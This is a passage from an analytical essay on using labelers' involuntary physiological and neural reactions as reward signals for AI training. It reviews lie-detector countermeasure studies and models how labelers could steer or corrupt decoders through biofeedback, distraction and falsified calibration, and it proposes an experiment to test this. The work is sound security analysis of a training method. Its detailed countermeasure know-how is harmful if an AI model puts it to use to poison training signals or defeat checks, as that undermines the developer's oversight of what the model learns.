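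The protocol has held up fairly well since then. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, report that it still detected more than 80 percent of people trained to use a more elaborate countermeasure. They think countermeasures have a modest effect on a well-designed version, and perhaps only when highly trained people use them. However, most P300 studies come from Rosenfeld's own laboratory. An independent team that published its first test of the protocol in 2016 supported the earlier findings but also reported vulnerabilities.

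Suppressing a memory may work better against brain measures than against sweat measures. Murphy and Rissman cite two papers, from 2013 and 2015, in which people reduced their P300 brain response by deliberately keeping a memory of an event out of mind. Changing the task might prevent this, and people may be unable to suppress their response to facts as familiar as their own name.

### A signal from caring about the result

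Zheng and colleagues tested a different defence, a test that shows people an item, waits for them to press a button, and then tells them whether the machine classified their response as a lie. It measures the P300 to the item and two brain responses to the verdict. People who are hiding something should care more about the verdict on the critical item than about the verdicts on other items, even if they give a neutral item a private meaning.

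The researchers assigned 90 people to three groups of 30. One group stole a ring in a staged crime, another did the same and learned a mental countermeasure, and the third was innocent. Everyone saw each of six items 60 times. The verdicts on the ring and the neutral items were random, though the participants did not know it.

| Signal | AUC without countermeasures | AUC with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
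| P300 to the item | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Early response to the verdict | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| P300 to the verdict | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| All three combined | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The P300 response to the verdict persisted despite the countermeasure, but the evidence that it was unaffected is weak. A statistical comparison favored "no effect" over "some effect" by only about 1.6 to 1, and the researchers treat 3 to 1 as moderate evidence. They tested only one countermeasure, which targeted the items, not the verdicts. Someone who knew how the test worked might learn to care about verdicts on neutral items, or stop caring about all verdicts after realizing they were random.

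### Brain scans are no safer

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. It is expensive and looks hard to fool, and companies were already selling it for lie detection by 2011. That year, *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues) tested it against countermeasures. Participants hid which of several dates was their birthday. The scans identified every person correctly without countermeasures, but accuracy fell to 33 percent when people secretly linked small movements to some of the other dates.

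Planning such movements activates the brain's motor areas, which leaves a trace. Purely mental methods avoid that problem. Murphy and Rissman describe a 2010 experiment in which a decoder trained on fMRI recordings could distinguish, with 83 percent accuracy, between faces that people correctly recognized and faces they correctly judged to be new. In a later study, researchers asked participants to disguise their memories. Participants treated new faces as familiar by thinking of someone similar, and when they saw a face they knew, they directed their attention away from any feeling of recognition. The decoder's accuracy dropped to chance.

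In *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019), Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues combined the same two ideas in a test with one secret number. Each of the 20 people they analyzed took the test without a secret, with a secret, and with a secret and a countermeasure. The researchers trained decoders on the first two conditions and tested them on all three. They set each decoder to flag 20 percent of people with no secret.

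| What the decoder used | Secrets detected without countermeasures | Secrets detected with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity in seven brain regions | 80% | 61% |
| Detailed patterns in those regions | 75% | 37% |
| Patterns across the whole brain | 65% | 42% |

In the table, the whole-brain decoder detected the fewest secrets to begin with, and its detection rate fell by 23 points, more than the rate for average activity. Hsu and colleagues suggest that whole-brain analysis may be more robust because its AUC did not fall significantly, but with 20 people, a real decline can easily fail to reach significance.

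This study also goes against the rule that adding responses to neutral items works better than hiding the response to the secret. The average response to the secret number in the seven regions fell by 36 percent, from 3.22 to 2.06 in the study's units, while the response to neutral numbers rose slightly, but not significantly. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the secret less meaningful. People may find it easier to redirect their attention than to control their sweat glands.

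### What people do when left to choose

In most experiments, researchers tell people which countermeasure to use and when. Elaad and Zvi wanted to know how often people would use one if they could choose. They gave 161 students the role of a murderer in a made-up case and told 120 of them that they could surround their one real lie with others by falsely answering "yes" to some neutral items. They could do this as often as they liked, and those who passed would keep two extra course credits.

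The guilty participants used the method 14 times on average, in a test with about 48 neutral items. Use varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12. Forty innocent students who received a similar offer still used it about seven times on average. Among the guilty, those who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire used the method more often, but narcissism explained only about a tenth of the variation. Narcissism had no relation to how strongly people's bodies reacted to the critical items.

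The method helped little. Average skin and pulse responses to the critical items were significantly smaller among students who were offered it. But the AUC for skin conductance was 0.78 with the method and 0.81 without it, compared with 0.74 and 0.81 for pulse, and 0.72 and 0.68 for breathing. None of these AUC differences was statistically significant, and students who used the method did not feel more successful than those who were not offered it.

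The experiment doesn't show how often people would think of a countermeasure unprompted, because the instructions supplied one. That countermeasure was also unusually overt, since an examiner could hear every "yes". People can look up better methods. In 2003, the National Research Council wrote that advice on beating the polygraph was already easy to find, and mentioned anecdotal evidence that more people were using countermeasures in US government screening.

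### Catching people who resist

An examiner may not need to defeat a countermeasure if they can tell that someone is using one. The simplest approach is to watch for movement. Matsuda and colleagues report that Japanese examiners look for repeated fidgeting, sighing or sniffing and ask the person to stop. Examiners in some other countries use pressure sensors in the chair and floor pads. Neither method detects mental countermeasures.

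Reaction times seemed to offer a way to catch those countermeasures as well, because carrying them out takes time. In the second of the 2004 experiments on the P300, people using the countermeasure could be detected by their slow responses to neutral items. By the third week their speed was back to normal, and many still beat the test. The complex trial protocol also exposed countermeasures through slow responses at first, but the delay disappeared when researchers trained people to carry out the countermeasure and press the button as a single action. Hsu and colleagues told people to answer as quickly as they could, and found no significant difference between average reaction times with the countermeasure (554 milliseconds) and without it (538 milliseconds).

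A third defence is to record several signals at once, in the hope that a person cannot manipulate them all. Since 2003, Japanese examiners have used a system that records skin conductance, heart rate, pulse and breathing together, partly because breathing has resisted mental countermeasures. Combining the signals is difficult. A common method converts each to a standard scale and takes the average, so a person who reacts by two standard deviations in breathing and not at all in the other three signals has an average reaction of only 0.5 standard deviations.

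Zheng and colleagues found the same problem. Without countermeasures, combining all three brain signals worked better than using any one alone. With countermeasures, the combination did worse than the P300 response to the verdict alone, because it included a signal that people had learned to distort. An examiner who knew that a person was resisting could rely on the P300, but the examiner is trying to find out whether the person is resisting.

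Even a good check produces many false alarms when few people resist. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 people use a countermeasure, and a check catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of everyone else. It flags 16 of the 20 people who are resisting and 98 of the 980 who are not, so

$$\frac{16}{16+98}\approx 14\%$$

of those flagged are resisting. To raise that to half, the check would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1.6 percent of the others.

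A second check would help if its errors were independent of the first check's. If it were equally accurate, the two checks together would flag about 13 people who were resisting and 10 who were not, but they would miss 7 of the original 20 resisters. But the errors probably overlap. A person who is naturally slow and restless could fail both a reaction-time check and a movement check without resisting.

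The National Research Council worked through a similar example for spies. It imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports, with an AUC of 0.90. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail. If they set it so that only 41 people fail, eight of the spies pass. Doctors can screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests because they often have a more accurate follow-up test, but the committee knew of none for the polygraph.

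People with nothing to hide may also use countermeasures because they fear a false result, as some of the innocent students in Elaad and Zvi's experiment may have done. The National Research Council cites evidence that some countermeasures make innocent people look more deceptive. Several US agencies told its committee that they might treat an employee or applicant judged to be using countermeasures as if they had failed the test.

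### Students with little to lose

The National Research Council called the evidence on the polygraph "scanty and scientifically weak", and research on countermeasures has many of the same faults. Most participants are students who commit a staged crime because an experimenter told them to. The guilty students in Elaad and Zvi's study rated their feelings of guilt at 52 out of 100 and could lose at most two course credits.

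Higher stakes could make physiological measurement harder or easier to defeat. The incentive studies suggest that a frightened suspect would react more strongly to critical items. But a person with a lot to lose could also practice for weeks. Hsu and colleagues gave people only 12 practice trials, with no biofeedback to show them their own brain activity.

These tests also depend on a fact that the examiner already knows, such as what the thief took, so the results may not carry over to labelers' opinions of a chatbot's answers. Even when the examiner knows the fact, a test may not show which answer was false. In several simulations of security screening that the National Research Council reviewed, examiners could not reliably identify the false answers, even when they could tell deceptive people from truthful ones.

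Ben-Shakhar found only two published field studies of the concealed information test's accuracy, both based on Israeli police cases. In one, the test wrongly implicated 2 percent of innocent people and missed 42 percent of guilty ones. In the other, the rates were 5 and 20 percent. Countermeasures may explain some of the misses, but there are other possible causes. The police asked only roughly two questions per case, right after a comparison-question test, when suspects' responses may already have faded. Some suspects may also have forgotten or never noticed the critical details. Field researchers can hardly separate these causes, because a suspect who beats the test has no reason to admit it.

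## Would a determined labeler be able to steer an involuntary channel?

People taking lie-detection tests have distorted most of the signals a developer might record, but a labeler who wants to steer a model has a different task, which is easier in some ways and harder in others.

| | Lie-detection examinee | Labeler | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Usually minutes, sometimes weeks | Possibly months of paid work | Labeler |
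| Warning | Items appear one at a time | Can read the prompt and skim both replies before reacting | Labeler |
| Goal | Pass a single verdict | Shift an average slightly | Labeler |
| Number of readings | From a few questions to several hundred brief presentations | Thousands | Developer |
| Basis of comparison | The person's own responses | Also other people's responses to the same replies | Developer |
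| Knowledge of the scoring | Guilty examinees know which item is critical | The decoder is hidden | Developer |
| Distortion needed | Blurring a difference is enough | Has to favor a chosen side | Developer |

A developer could avoid giving the labeler advance warning by showing replies one word at a time, as Gherman and Zander did with their statements. Their display showed a four-letter word for 0.86 seconds. At that speed, two 300-word replies would take almost nine minutes to read.

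### How hard does a labeler have to push?

Suppose a decoder compares a labeler's reactions to two replies and marks down the reply that caused the stronger one. The gap between the two reactions varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, and honest reactions favor the correct verdict by $m$ on average. If the labeler deliberately pushes the gap the other way by $\delta$, the decoder is right with probability

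$$\Phi(m-\delta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Weak decoders are easier to steer because the labeler has a smaller honest reaction to overcome. A decoder that is right 66 percent of the time has an $m$ of 0.41, so a push of 0.41 lowers its accuracy to 50 percent, and a push of 0.82 makes it wrong 66 percent of the time. If the decoder is right 90 percent of the time, it takes a push of 1.28 to lower its accuracy to 50 percent.

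To steer the channel, a labeler would have to distort the readings consistently. Fidgeting at random might double the noise and lower the decoder's accuracy from 66 to 58 percent, but the developer could make up for that by collecting four times as many readings.

Taking more readings can expose a steady push, though it cannot cancel it. Suppose the developer knows from other people how readers typically react to each reply. Over 200 pairs on one topic, a labeler's average gap has a standard error of about 0.07, so a push of 0.41 is nearly six standard errors. With only two pairs about a particular company, the standard error is 0.71 and the same push cannot be detected. As with ordinary labels, even a clear deviation might be sincere disagreement.

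### What biofeedback can teach

*Biofeedback* shows people a live measurement of their own body so that they can learn to change it. In *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues (2023) trained people to enlarge and shrink their pupils under constant lighting. Participants practiced for a total of 45 minutes over three days, making 30 attempts of 15 seconds in each direction per day. They imagined frightening or joyful scenes to enlarge their pupils, and relaxed and focused on their breathing to shrink them, while a circle on the screen showed the result. A control group used the same strategies but saw a recording of someone else's circle.

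People who saw feedback on their own pupils gained much more control over them than those who didn't, with 27 people in each group. They kept that control when the feedback circle disappeared, so hiding the decoder would not stop a labeler who had practiced elsewhere. In a separate group of 25, people had some control before training, just from hearing about the strategies.

Holding the pupils wide or narrow for several seconds is different from controlling how they react to a particular reply. In *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation*, Imhof, Raschle and colleagues (2026) played 60 unpleasant and 60 neutral sounds to 23 people who had completed similar training. Participants' pupils widened more after a sound when they were trying to either enlarge or shrink them than when they simply listened. Imhof and colleagues suggest that the effort itself widens the pupil. Smaller pupils may also have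 more room to widen, since Meissner and colleagues found larger reactions when pupils started out smaller. Heart rate did change in line with participants' intentions, slowing most when they tried to shrink their pupils.

A labeler might therefore find it easier to exaggerate a pupil reaction than to hide one. If the decoder treated wide pupils as a bad sign, the labeler could make a mental effort only while reading the reply they wanted to lose.

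People can also learn to raise their skin conductance at will. In *The effects of a Self-Alert Training (SAT) program in adults with ADHD*, Salomone, Fleming and colleagues (2015) taught this as a way to stay alert. Trainers played a loud noise five times and showed participants the jump it caused in their skin conductance. Participants then tried to recreate the feeling without the noise. They practiced until they could produce five clear jumps on the trainer's cue, five at moments of their own choosing, and five without seeing the recording. Everyone learned this within two sessions of about 80 minutes. The results do not include the size of the jumps, so they don't show whether people could match the strength of a natural reaction.

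Lowering skin conductance seems less reliable. *Feasibility of a Single-Session Electrodermal Biofeedback Intervention for State Anxiety* reports that skin conductance fell during one session of biofeedback, but a follow-up study did not consistently reproduce this. In the follow-up, it also fell somewhat in the control condition, and one group that received feedback showed no significant drop.

People gain only modest control over their brain activity. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between real-time neurofeedback training parameters* (Galang, Velásquez and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 55 groups of healthy adults who saw live feedback on their brain activity. Between the first and last sessions, activity moved in the intended direction by about a third of a standard deviation (0.40 with EEG and 0.19 with fMRI). Among EEG rhythms, the reported figures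 are 0.66 for the sensorimotor rhythm, which is related to movement, and 0.18 for alpha, which is related to relaxation, although the paper's text reverses the order. Rewards such as money made no significant difference.

These figures give the change relative to differences between people, so they are not directly comparable to the pushes in the earlier example, which were relative to the noise in one person's readings.

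Some people do not learn to control their brain rhythms through neurofeedback, and Galang and colleagues cite an estimate of 38 percent. In *Eyes-Closed Resting EEG Predicts the Learning of Alpha Down-Regulation in Neurofeedback Training*, 8 of 29 people failed to lower their alpha rhythm over two days. *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children* classified 21 of 26 children with ADHD as learners after eight sessions. But 8 of the 22 children who received sham feedback also met its definition, so some of the apparent learning is probably chance. Someone organizing a coalition of labelers could test recruits and keep only those who learned.

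### Can people choose which way a reaction goes?

Brain rhythms change over seconds or minutes, but a reward decoder may use a response that begins within a second. *Emotion regulation or dual task?* (Sambuco, Versace and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can control one such response, the *late positive potential*. This is a rise in brain voltage that starts about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears and is larger for emotional pictures, pleasant or unpleasant, than for neutral ones. The researchers showed 107 people emotional pictures and asked them to strengthen their feelings, weaken them or simply look.

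Participants' ratings followed the instructions. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, unpleasant pictures averaged 5.38 when people tried to strengthen their feelings, 5.10 when they simply looked and 4.79 when they tried to weaken them. The brain response shrank under both instructions, and the data favored no difference between them by about nine to one. A decoder using signals from across the scalp distinguished emotional from neutral pictures 75 percent of the time, but the two instructions only 55 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

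Sambuco and colleagues conclude that any demanding mental task takes attention away from the picture. Participants could change what they reported but could not choose whether their brain response rose or fell, which is good news for a developer. But a labeler comparing two replies might not need to control the direction. If the decoder favored replies that provoked a large response, the labeler could do mental arithmetic while reading the one they disliked. The reduction in the study was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for unpleasant pictures, but participants had no feedback on their brain responses and nothing to gain by practicing.

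Earlier research often reported more control. *Mapping the Digital Mind* combines 14 studies in which reinterpreting unpleasant pictures reduced the response to them by 0.65 standard deviations. It finds that the results varied no more than expected by chance. This is suspiciously uniform, because *Neural characteristics of cognitive reappraisal success and failure* describes studies in which the response shrank, grew or stayed the same. Sambuco and colleagues also point out that experiments that only ask people to weaken their feelings cannot distinguish emotional control from distraction.

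Distraction also interferes with error-related potentials, the signals used in the robot-arm experiments. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, people operated a brain-computer interface by imagining movements while doing other tasks. The peak of their response to the interface's errors did not change, but decoding accuracy fell, while remaining above chance. The paper also cites studies in which the response to errors shrank as attention declined.

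A labeler could therefore concentrate on mistakes in replies they dislike and let their mind wander when replies they favor contain mistakes. In the reward formula from the second robot-arm study, with α = 0.3, lowering the decoder's estimated probability of an error from 80 to 60 percent would cut the penalty from 0.09 to 0.03.

Caring about the result might change the response without any deliberate effort. *Motivational Influences on Performance Monitoring and Cognitive Control Across the Adult Lifespan* describes an experiment in which each trial was worth either 5 or 100 points, which participants could exchange for money. They performed equally well on both, but their brains responded much more strongly to errors on the 100-point trials. Another experiment reviewed in the same paper found no such effect from money, and *Long-Distance Runners and Sprinters Show Different Performance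 Monitoring* found none from motivation when it compared motivated and unmotivated athletes. All three studies measured how people reacted to their own errors, so they only hint at how someone with an outside stake would react to a model's errors.

### Corrupting the decoder at calibration

When a decoder learns from stated choices, as in Chang and colleagues' mouse-tracking study, a labeler who lies about those choices during calibration may not need to control their reactions afterwards. Suppose the labeler's reactions average $+m$ to replies they prefer and $-m$ to the others, and they reverse a share $q$ of their stated choices. The decoder then sees an average reaction to "preferred" replies of

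$$(1-q)m-qm=(1-2q)m.$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, a simple linear decoder still learns the right direction, though less clearly. Above one half, it decodes every later reaction backwards. With 160 calibration items, the labeler would have to lie about more than 80 to cause this reversal, and a few test pairs with an obvious winner would expose it.

A more flexible decoder that also takes the text of the replies as input is easier to corrupt. By lying about only one topic, a labeler could train it to reverse the meaning of their reactions on that topic. Even if their later reactions were natural, the decoder would still misread them in the direction the labeler wanted.

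Some calibrations rely on assumed reactions instead. Gherman and Zander assumed that their preselected students would agree with half of the moral statements and disagree with the rest, and dropped any answers that contradicted this. An impostor could fake the selection questionnaires and press the expected buttons, which would keep every statement in the data with the wrong label. This would have mattered little in that experiment, because the decoder could not detect agreement, but a better decoder would have learned the impostor's reactions backwards.

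Calibrating the decoder on obvious mistakes, such as a robot dropping a block, gives the labeler no control over the calibration labels. But the labeler could imagine clenching a fist each time the robot makes a mistake. The decoder uses whatever best separates mistakes from correct moves, so it might come to rely on that signal. The labeler could then mark any reply as a mistake by imagining the same movement.

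A labeler who deliberately imagined a movement would turn a passive brain-computer interface into an *active* one, which responds to brain activity that the user controls. The decoder would also look unusually accurate during calibration, so the developer might value this labeler's readings more than other people's. Filtering out eye and muscle signals would not remove the brain activity from an imagined movement. The developer could restrict the decoder to the timing and scalp location of a normal error response, but would lose any other useful information in the recording.

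Fitting a labeler's decoder to other people's data prevents the labeler from corrupting it. In the first robot-arm study, Kim and colleagues fitted each person's decoder to recordings of the other eleven participants, and most decoders still worked well. One dishonest participant would have supplied about 9 percent of the data for anyone else's decoder. However, this approach probably works best for reactions that people share. Santaniello and colleagues' decoders did no better than guessing on new people, and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many systems of this kind need calibration for each user or adjustment during use.

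A shared decoder is also easier for an outsider to imitate. Kim and colleagues used a public dataset and a published decoder design, so a labeler with an EEG headset could build a similar decoder and practice against it. They also suggest updating the decoder occasionally as people's responses change, which would give a labeler another chance to corrupt it.

In the second robot-arm study, Kim and colleagues found that brain signals sped up training even for participants whose decoders were only moderately accurate. They present this as a sign of robustness. But a training method that can learn from weak signals could presumably also learn from weak signals that a labeler has deliberately distorted.

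### Sincere reactions can still be biased

Even a decoder that nobody could fool would record a committed partisan's bias. Gherman and Zander's students, for example, all favored equality between social groups. In an earlier study they describe, the participants had Christian values and read statements calling euthanasia acceptable or unacceptable. If a developer trained one model on each panel's reactions, the two models could answer such questions quite differently, even though everyone had reacted sincerely.

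People can therefore steer a model just by becoming labelers. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a question, but one side is twice as likely to apply for the job. That side then makes up two-thirds of the panel, and the recorded preference is 67–33. To produce the same result on an evenly divided panel, a third of the labelers on the opposing side would have to lie. The people who applied are reacting sincerely, so they need no training to fake their responses, and a lie detector would not catch them.

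Ordinary votes also reflect who becomes a labeler, but people can set their own views aside when they vote. A fair-minded labeler can say that an essay is clearly written even if they hate the policy it supports, whereas a decoder that detects disgust cannot distinguish disgust at the writing from disgust at the policy. Involuntary signals could therefore add more bias than votes on questions about quality or accuracy.

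A defender of these signals could blame the panel rather than the signal. If the developer recruited a representative panel, or gave an overrepresented side less weight, sincere reactions would together reflect public opinion. In the example, halving the weight of the larger side would restore the even split.

This is a fair answer for questions of public opinion, but the developer has to know who is on which side, and labelers who want to steer the model can lie about that. Matching the panel to the public by age, sex and region would not help if the people who applied were the most committed in every group. Inviting people at random would help if most accepted, but many would probably refuse to spend hours wearing electrodes.

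The equipment also keeps panels small. If a developer randomly chose 12 people from an evenly divided public, at least eight would come from the same side 39 percent of the time.

The signal can cause bias even with a representative panel. The late positive potential grows with the intensity of an emotion, and a signal of approval or disapproval might do the same. If a fifth of the panel reacted against a reply five times as strongly as the rest reacted in its favor, the average would be negative. The developer could reduce each reaction to a yes or no, but that would discard the detail that makes these signals attractive.

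### How to test it

No published study appears to have tested whether people can deliberately steer a model through a physiological reward signal. Researchers could test this with existing equipment by having people read pairs of chatbot replies, one recommending tea and the other coffee. A coin toss would decide which drink each person trying to steer the model had to promote, so that their own taste would not affect the result. The experiment would need six groups.

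| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Honest readers | Read normally while equipment records their reactions |
| Button steerers | Promote the assigned drink through ordinary votes |
| Untrained steerers | Promote it through their reactions, using any method they can think of |
| Trained steerers | Do the same after a week of biofeedback from a copy of the decoder |
| Disrupters | Make their readings useless without favoring either drink |
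| Sincere partisans | Read normally, but already strongly prefer tea or coffee |

Participants assigned to steer would learn their role before calibration, so that they could try to corrupt the calibration. The researchers would score each person's recordings twice, once with a decoder fitted to that person and once with a decoder fitted to honest readers. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the steering came from corrupting the calibration.

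Each steerer would receive a bonus of up to $500, depending on how far the trained model moved towards their drink, and would lose it if the researchers identified them. The bonus would be based on the model rather than the decoder's readings because changes in those readings might never affect the model. The other groups would receive a fixed payment.

To measure the effect, the researchers would mix each participant's readings with those of nine honest readers, train a small model on them, and count how often it recommended each drink on new prompts. The main result would be the shift steerers achieved through their reactions divided by the shift button steerers achieved through votes. If votes moved the model by 10 percentage points and trained reactions moved it by 8, the involuntary channel would offer little protection. The researchers would also record how many steerers they caught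 and how many sincere partisans they wrongly accused.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need about 64 people in each group, or 384 in total. The neurofeedback studies that Galang and colleagues reviewed averaged 16 participants. A smaller first experiment could compare only the button steerers and the trained steerers. If the trained steerers failed, the researchers could retest those who had improved most after another month of practice, since a contractor might have that long to learn.

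## Can payments and involuntary signals be combined?

A developer could ask labelers for a report while recording an involuntary signal, and fine anyone whose report contradicts the signal. The model would learn only from the reports, and the signal would be used only to deter false ones. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tried this in 2009 on a public finance problem rather than AI training. It is the only known experiment in which people's pay depended on whether their reports matched their measured brain activity.

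### The free-rider problem

Suppose five neighbors are considering hiring a security guard for $25. Four of them value the guard at $9 and one at $1, so the guard is worth $37 to the group. If they share the cost in proportion to the benefits they report, each of the four pays $6.08. One of the four could claim a benefit of only $1, pay 86 cents and still get the guard, because the reported benefits would total $29. But if two of them do this, the total falls to $21, which is less than the guard's price, so they don't hire one.

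Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that no rule can guarantee all four properties economists would like: the group buys the good exactly when it is worth more than it costs, honesty is everyone's best choice whatever the others do, the taxes cover the cost exactly, and nobody expects to lose by taking part. VCG payments, for example, have the first two properties but generally collect too much or too little.

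In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) point out that the proof assumes the group knows only what people choose to report. They show that all four properties become possible if the group also has a reading of each person's value, even a fairly inaccurate one. They call rules that use such readings *neurally informed mechanisms*; later work calls them *neurometrically informed*.

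### A tax on contradiction

Ten people each made 50 decisions in an fMRI scanner. Each time, a screen showed for four seconds how much an imaginary public good was worth to the participant, which was either low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10). The participant then saw the size of the group, from 5 to 25 people, and the total cost, which was always $5 per member. They had three seconds to report their value as "high" or "low". The group got the good if the reports added up to more than the cost, counting each "high" as $9 and each "low" as $1.

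A decoder predicted the participant's value from brain activity recorded around the time of the first screen. For each prediction, the researchers trained the decoder on that participant's other 49 trials. If the group got the good, each member paid a tax that depended on both the report and the prediction.

| | Decoder guesses "high" | Decoder guesses "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant reports "high"** | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
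| **Participant reports "low"** | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

The group then shared any surplus or shortfall equally. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, described the principle in Caltech's announcement as "penalizing you when I think you are lying".

Let $q$ be the probability that the decoder guesses correctly. Leaving aside the equal sharing, a participant with a high value pays $16-15q$ dollars on average for an honest report and $50q-20$ for a false one. Honesty therefore saves

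$$65q-36$$

dollars, which is $3 at 60 percent accuracy and zero at about 55 percent. At 50 percent, lying is $3.50 cheaper. A participant with a low value does better by being honest at any accuracy from 50 percent up.

Participants reported high values honestly 99.5 percent of the time and low values 96.5 percent of the time. Their groups obtained 93 percent of the benefit possible had everyone's value been known. The best possible rule without scans that kept the other three properties would have obtained 23 percent, according to a calculation rather than a test with participants.

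### What kept participants honest?

The decoder was right 56 percent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points. That is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time. In an earlier calibration experiment with 14 people, accuracy was 60 percent with a standard error of 2 points, which is better evidence that the scans carried some information. But those people did not know anyone was predicting their values, so they had no reason to interfere.

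Participants in the main experiment could not see how accurate the decoder was. The researchers told them about the 60 percent figure, and afterwards they guessed 64 percent on average. At 64 percent accuracy, a participant with a high value saves $5.60 per trial by being honest, compared with 40 cents at the measured 56 percent. The real stakes were a tenth of these amounts because participants earned five times their average result over 50 trials.

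Their honesty thus depended on their belief in the decoder, and they would presumably have given the same reports if the scanner had recorded nothing. That belief can survive one session without feedback, but a labeler who received fines for months could work out the decoder's true accuracy. Over 1,000 honest labels, a decoder that is right 56 percent of the time will disagree with the labeler about 440 times, compared with about 360 times for one that is right 64 percent of the time. Chance moves either count by only about 15.

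When the decoder is right 56 percent of the time, members can also lose money on average by taking part. In a group of five with three high-value members, an honest low-value member loses an average of 64 cents at that accuracy, compared with an average gain of 20 cents when the decoder is right 60 percent of the time.

The instructions may also have encouraged honesty. The researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, gave them the calculations and tested them on the rules, so that any lies would not be due to confusion (instructions reproduced in Krajbich 2011, a doctoral thesis). But no comparison group received the same coaching without the scanner, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tax from that of the advice.

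Applying the method to labelers raises two further problems. First, a developer calibrating on labelers' opinions would not know the correct readings of the scans used to train the decoder. The researchers knew them because they had assigned the values themselves.

Participants also had a financial incentive to help the decoder. The instructions allowed them to try to control their brain activity, but explained that they would earn more if the decoder read it accurately. An honest participant's average tax was $3.50 at 60 percent accuracy and 25 cents at 70 percent. A labeler who wants to steer a model has an incentive to hinder the decoder instead. Krajbich and colleagues concede that their method "might not be viable if subjects could interfere with the technology".

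### Follow-up experiments without a scanner

Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel (2017) report two more experiments in *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design*. They found that the approach still works when there are many possible values, and for most people who dislike risk or losses. Krajbich's thesis describes two experiments on the same questions, in which a computer generated the signals and nobody was scanned.

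In one of these, 50 Caltech students played with a signal that was right 80 percent of the time. They were honest about low values 98 percent of the time but honest about high values only 88 percent of the time, although the signal was far more accurate than the 2009 decoder.

In the other experiment, thirty students chose how much to contribute to a public good, with 20 possible values, and played 20 rounds with signals and 20 without. The signal fell at random within 10 points of the true value, and the fine grew with the square of the gap between the signal and the report. Without signals, students understated their values by 5.5 points on average, and the gap grew over time. With signals, the average understatement was 0.02 points, and groups obtained 99.95 percent of the possible benefit, compared with 88 percent without. Since the same students played both ways, the fines clearly affected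 their reports. But the students could not influence the random number generator that produced the signals, so the experiment tested the payments and not the security of the signal.

The thesis also proves that the approach works with any signal, however weak, provided that its distribution differs for each possible value and people cannot manipulate it. The designer takes a proper scoring rule, which pays most on average for an honest report, and scales up the payments until the expected loss from lying exceeds the largest possible gain.

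### How large must the fine be?

For a labeler with an outside stake, the condition is simple. Suppose one false label is worth $G$ to the labeler, the decoder identifies their true opinion with probability $q$, and they pay a fine $T$ whenever their report contradicts the decoder. An honest report costs $(1-q)T$ on average and a false one costs $qT$. Honesty is the better choice if

$$(2q-1)\,T \ge G.$$

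The earlier example of a labeler for whom each false label is worth $25 shows what this means in practice.

| Decoder accuracy | Fine needed | Average fine on an honest label | Both amounts if G = $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25G | 0.13G | $31 and $3 |
| 66% | 3.1G | 1.1G | $78 and $27 |
| 60% | 5G | 2G | $125 and $50 |
| 56% | 8.3G | 3.7G | $208 and $92 |
| 50% | No fine works | – | – |

The 66 percent row matches Gherman and Zander's decoder for factual errors. Their decoder for agreement, the judgment that matters most in steering, belongs in the last row.

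At 60 percent accuracy, a developer could pay every labeler an extra $50 per label to cover wrongful fines. Honest labelers would then break even on average, but the standard deviation of their pay over 100 labels would be about $610. That is worse than the $420 under the peer prediction scheme in which labelers pay a charge up front.

The decoder is also less accurate than average for some people. If it reads someone correctly only 55 percent of the time, they pay $56.25 in fines per honest label on average and get $50 back. They lose money through no fault of their own, and the fine is no longer large enough to make honesty their best choice. People with unusual reactions would be hurt most if the developer fitted the decoder to other people's data.

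The fines may also penalize labelers who do the job well, such as those who set aside their dislike of a policy when judging an essay or change their minds after a moment's thought.

A developer could avoid most wrongful fines by penalizing only labelers with an unusually high overall rate of contradictions. But like random re-labeling, this would miss someone who lies on only one topic.

### One countermeasure undoes the fine

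The condition assumes that the decoder works equally well on honest and dishonest labelers. A dishonest labeler can use a countermeasure on the labels they falsify and react naturally to the rest. If the countermeasure lowers the decoder's accuracy to $q'$ on those labels, honesty is the better choice only if

$$(q+q'-1)\,T \ge G.$$

Suppose $q$ is 60 percent. If a labeler can reduce the decoder to guessing, $q'$ falls to 50 percent and the necessary fine doubles from 5G to 10G. Honest labelers then pay 4G per label, on average, in wrongful fines. If $q'$ falls to 40 percent, the left side is zero and no fine works, because false labels are fined no more often than honest ones.

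If $q'$ is below 40 percent, the scheme pays labelers to lie. With a $125 fine and a $50 allowance, a labeler who can lower $q'$ to 30 percent pays an average of $37.50 in fines per false label. They keep the remaining $12.50 of the allowance, in addition to the $25 they gain from steering. Raising the fine would make this worse if the allowance rose in proportion.

The countermeasure has to reduce the decoder's accuracy by 20 points, from 60 to 40 percent, or by 12 points if the decoder starts at 56 percent. Hsu and colleagues' participants reduced detection by 19 to 38 points after brief practice. These figures may not carry over to labelers, because hiding an opinion about a chatbot's answer is a different task. But a developer would need evidence that labelers cannot manage a reduction of the required size, and nobody has tested whether they can.

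### What economists know about imperfect checks

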